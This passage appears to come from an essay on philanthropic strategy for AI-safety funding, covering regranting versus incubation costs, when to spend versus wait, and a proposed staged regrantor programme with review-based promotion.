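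EA Funds thinks organisations are scarce, and that new ones need founders. Its new Transformative AI Fund can't create founders from nothing, but it argues that more people will try if trying is easier. Someone with a safe job may not be willing to spend months raising money for an uncertain project, but a quick $25,000 grant could let them test the idea first. Manifund hopes its regrants will work the same way. They seem to help people who already have an idea, such as the founder of Neuronpedia, but they are less likely to reach a competent manager who has never thought of starting a safety organisation.

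Recruitment and incubation can reach that manager. Muehlhauser wrote that much of Coefficient's success in creating organisations came from finding founders outside its immediate networks, and that it finds more founders when staff spend more time searching. Halcyon Futures, which incubates and funds new organisations, reports that it has helped launch 30 organisations and companies, which have raised $500 million in further funding. BlueDot brings people to San Francisco for a five-day Incubator Week and offers them up to $200,000 if it backs their pitch. The first 50 participants have raised more than $10 million from other funders.

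These totals are impressive, but they have the same weaknesses as Manifund's success stories. A fair comparison would divide the cost of each attempt by the chance that it produces a lasting organisation that wouldn't otherwise exist:

- $25,000 regrants, if one in 50 succeeds: $25,000 / (1/50) = $1.25 million per organisation
- incubation at $200,000 per founder, if one in five succeeds: $200,000 / (1/5) = $1 million per organisation

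If incubation succeeded only one time in ten, it would cost $2 million per organisation and the regrants would be cheaper. These success rates are invented, and no funder seems to have published real ones.

Kim suggests splitting up the work. Applicants now have to work out what the field needs, design a project and show that they can run it. Specialists could do the first two jobs, leaving the funder to judge whether a particular person can carry out the plan. Regrantors would fit well into this system because they say their main strength is judging people they know. A regrantor with five hours a month probably can't work out what the field lacks, but might know who should run a project someone else has designed.

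### Spending now or waiting

A donor who can't find enough good projects could keep the money for later. Waiting a year is better if

(1 + r) × (1 − q) × (1 + g) > 1

where r is the return on the money, q is the chance that the money becomes useless during the year, for instance because transformative AI arrives first, and g is how much better the best available grants become. With a 7% return and no change in the grants, the donor should wait if q is 5% (1.07 × 0.95 = 1.02) but spend if q is 25% (1.07 × 0.75 = 0.80). If grants will be 40% better next year, the donor should wait even in the second case, because 0.80 × 1.4 = 1.12.

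A donor who waits might make better grants, because the field will have more organisations to choose from and funders will have seen more results. The donor also avoids approving mediocre projects just to meet a spending target. But if billions of dollars arrive in the meantime, the best projects will already have money, and the donor's later grants will do less good.

Another of Coefficient's arguments against waiting is that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years. It raised its 2026 giving to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion, partly to prepare those charities for future donors. EA Funds wants a similar increase for AI.

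How quickly donors should spend depends most on their beliefs about AI progress. Mowshowitz was comfortable with waiting in 2021, but by 2024 he thought AI-safety donors should spend much more aggressively. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also concludes, using a mathematical model, that donors should probably be spending more. A commenter objected that the model's 2% discount rate, which covers the risk of human extinction from causes other than AI, was far too high, and found it odd that the heaviest spending begins only after the most likely date for human-level AI. A lower discount rate would strengthen the case for patience, but q in the formula above would still be high for anyone who expects transformative AI within a few years.

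The case for speed doesn't necessarily favour regranting. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, the proposal for staged grants discussed earlier, calls for $1 billion to $50 billion a year across the field within two to three years. Even $1 billion would require 10,000 regrantors with $100,000 each. Large organisations can use money sooner because they already have managers and can buy computing power at once. Timaeus took three years to go from its first regrant to the merger that brought $160 million. If AI changes the world in 2028, most organisations that begin with a $25,000 regrant in 2027 will still be small.

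Small, fast grants would still be useful in that case, for example to let a researcher finish an urgent experiment, but regrantors would have less reason to seed organisations. Seeding makes more sense for someone who thinks the field has five or ten years. A donor who is unsure could put most of the money into organisations that can grow now and a smaller part into regranting, since even $20 million a year would be ten times Manifund's last round.

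### A programme that grows in stages

Instead of starting with $100 million, a programme could give many people small budgets and increase them only after someone has reviewed the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons already adjust individual budgets in this way. A full-sized version might look like this:

| Stage | Regrantors | Annual budget each | Total | Approximate grants |
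| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial | 100 | $50,000 | $5M | 360 |
| Part-time | 50 | $500,000 | $25M | 500 |
| Professional | 14 | $5M | $70M | 140 |

People with good records, such as Becker or Ryan Kidd, could start with $500,000. Everyone else would start with $50,000 and could move up after a year. Reviewers who didn't choose the regrantors would spend ten hours on each of the 140 large grants and three hours on each of a sample of 300 smaller ones. That comes to 2,300 hours, slightly more than a year of full-time work for one person, which is little for a programme of this size.

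At full size, 14people who are essentially professional grantmakers would control 70% of the money. The other 150 would give away $30 million, and the programme would decide whom to promote based on their grants. This seems the most realistic way for regranting to reach $100 million a year, but it supports only part of Manifund's claim. Adding regrantors is an easy way to test people and fund small projects, but giving away most of the money would still require finding a few people who can do the job almost full-time.

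The reviews might not find those people reliably. Suppose 20 of the 100 trial regrantors are exceptional. After a year, each has a 70% chance of promotion, and each of the other 80 has a 40% chance because some will have made lucky grants. The programme would promote about 14 exceptional regrantors and 32 ordinary ones, so the exceptional share would rise only from 20% to 30%. A second review of the same accuracy would raise it to about 43%. More reviews would help, but at one a year they might take longer than some donors think they have.

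Regrantors might also choose projects that will look good within a year over slower research. Reviewers could reduce this by judging whether a grant was sensible given what the regrantor knew at the time, and by giving some credit for unusual bets that failed. The programme should let regrantors carry over unspent money without losing their place, or they will rush to make poor grants before each deadline.

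Successful regrantors may leave or become too busy. Manifund is proud that Becker went from regranting to METR, and he has since joined Anthropic. Such moves may be good for the field, but they make it hard to plan a programme in which 14 people control most of the money. The programme would need to have replacements ready and accept giving less in some years.

Finally, the staff of a programme with an annual target will be tempted to promote people just to meet it. Before each expansion, reviewers could compare the grants made with the most recently added money against what Coefficient or another large funder would have done with the same amount. If the regrantors' grants look worse, the programme should stop growing, even if donors are offering more.
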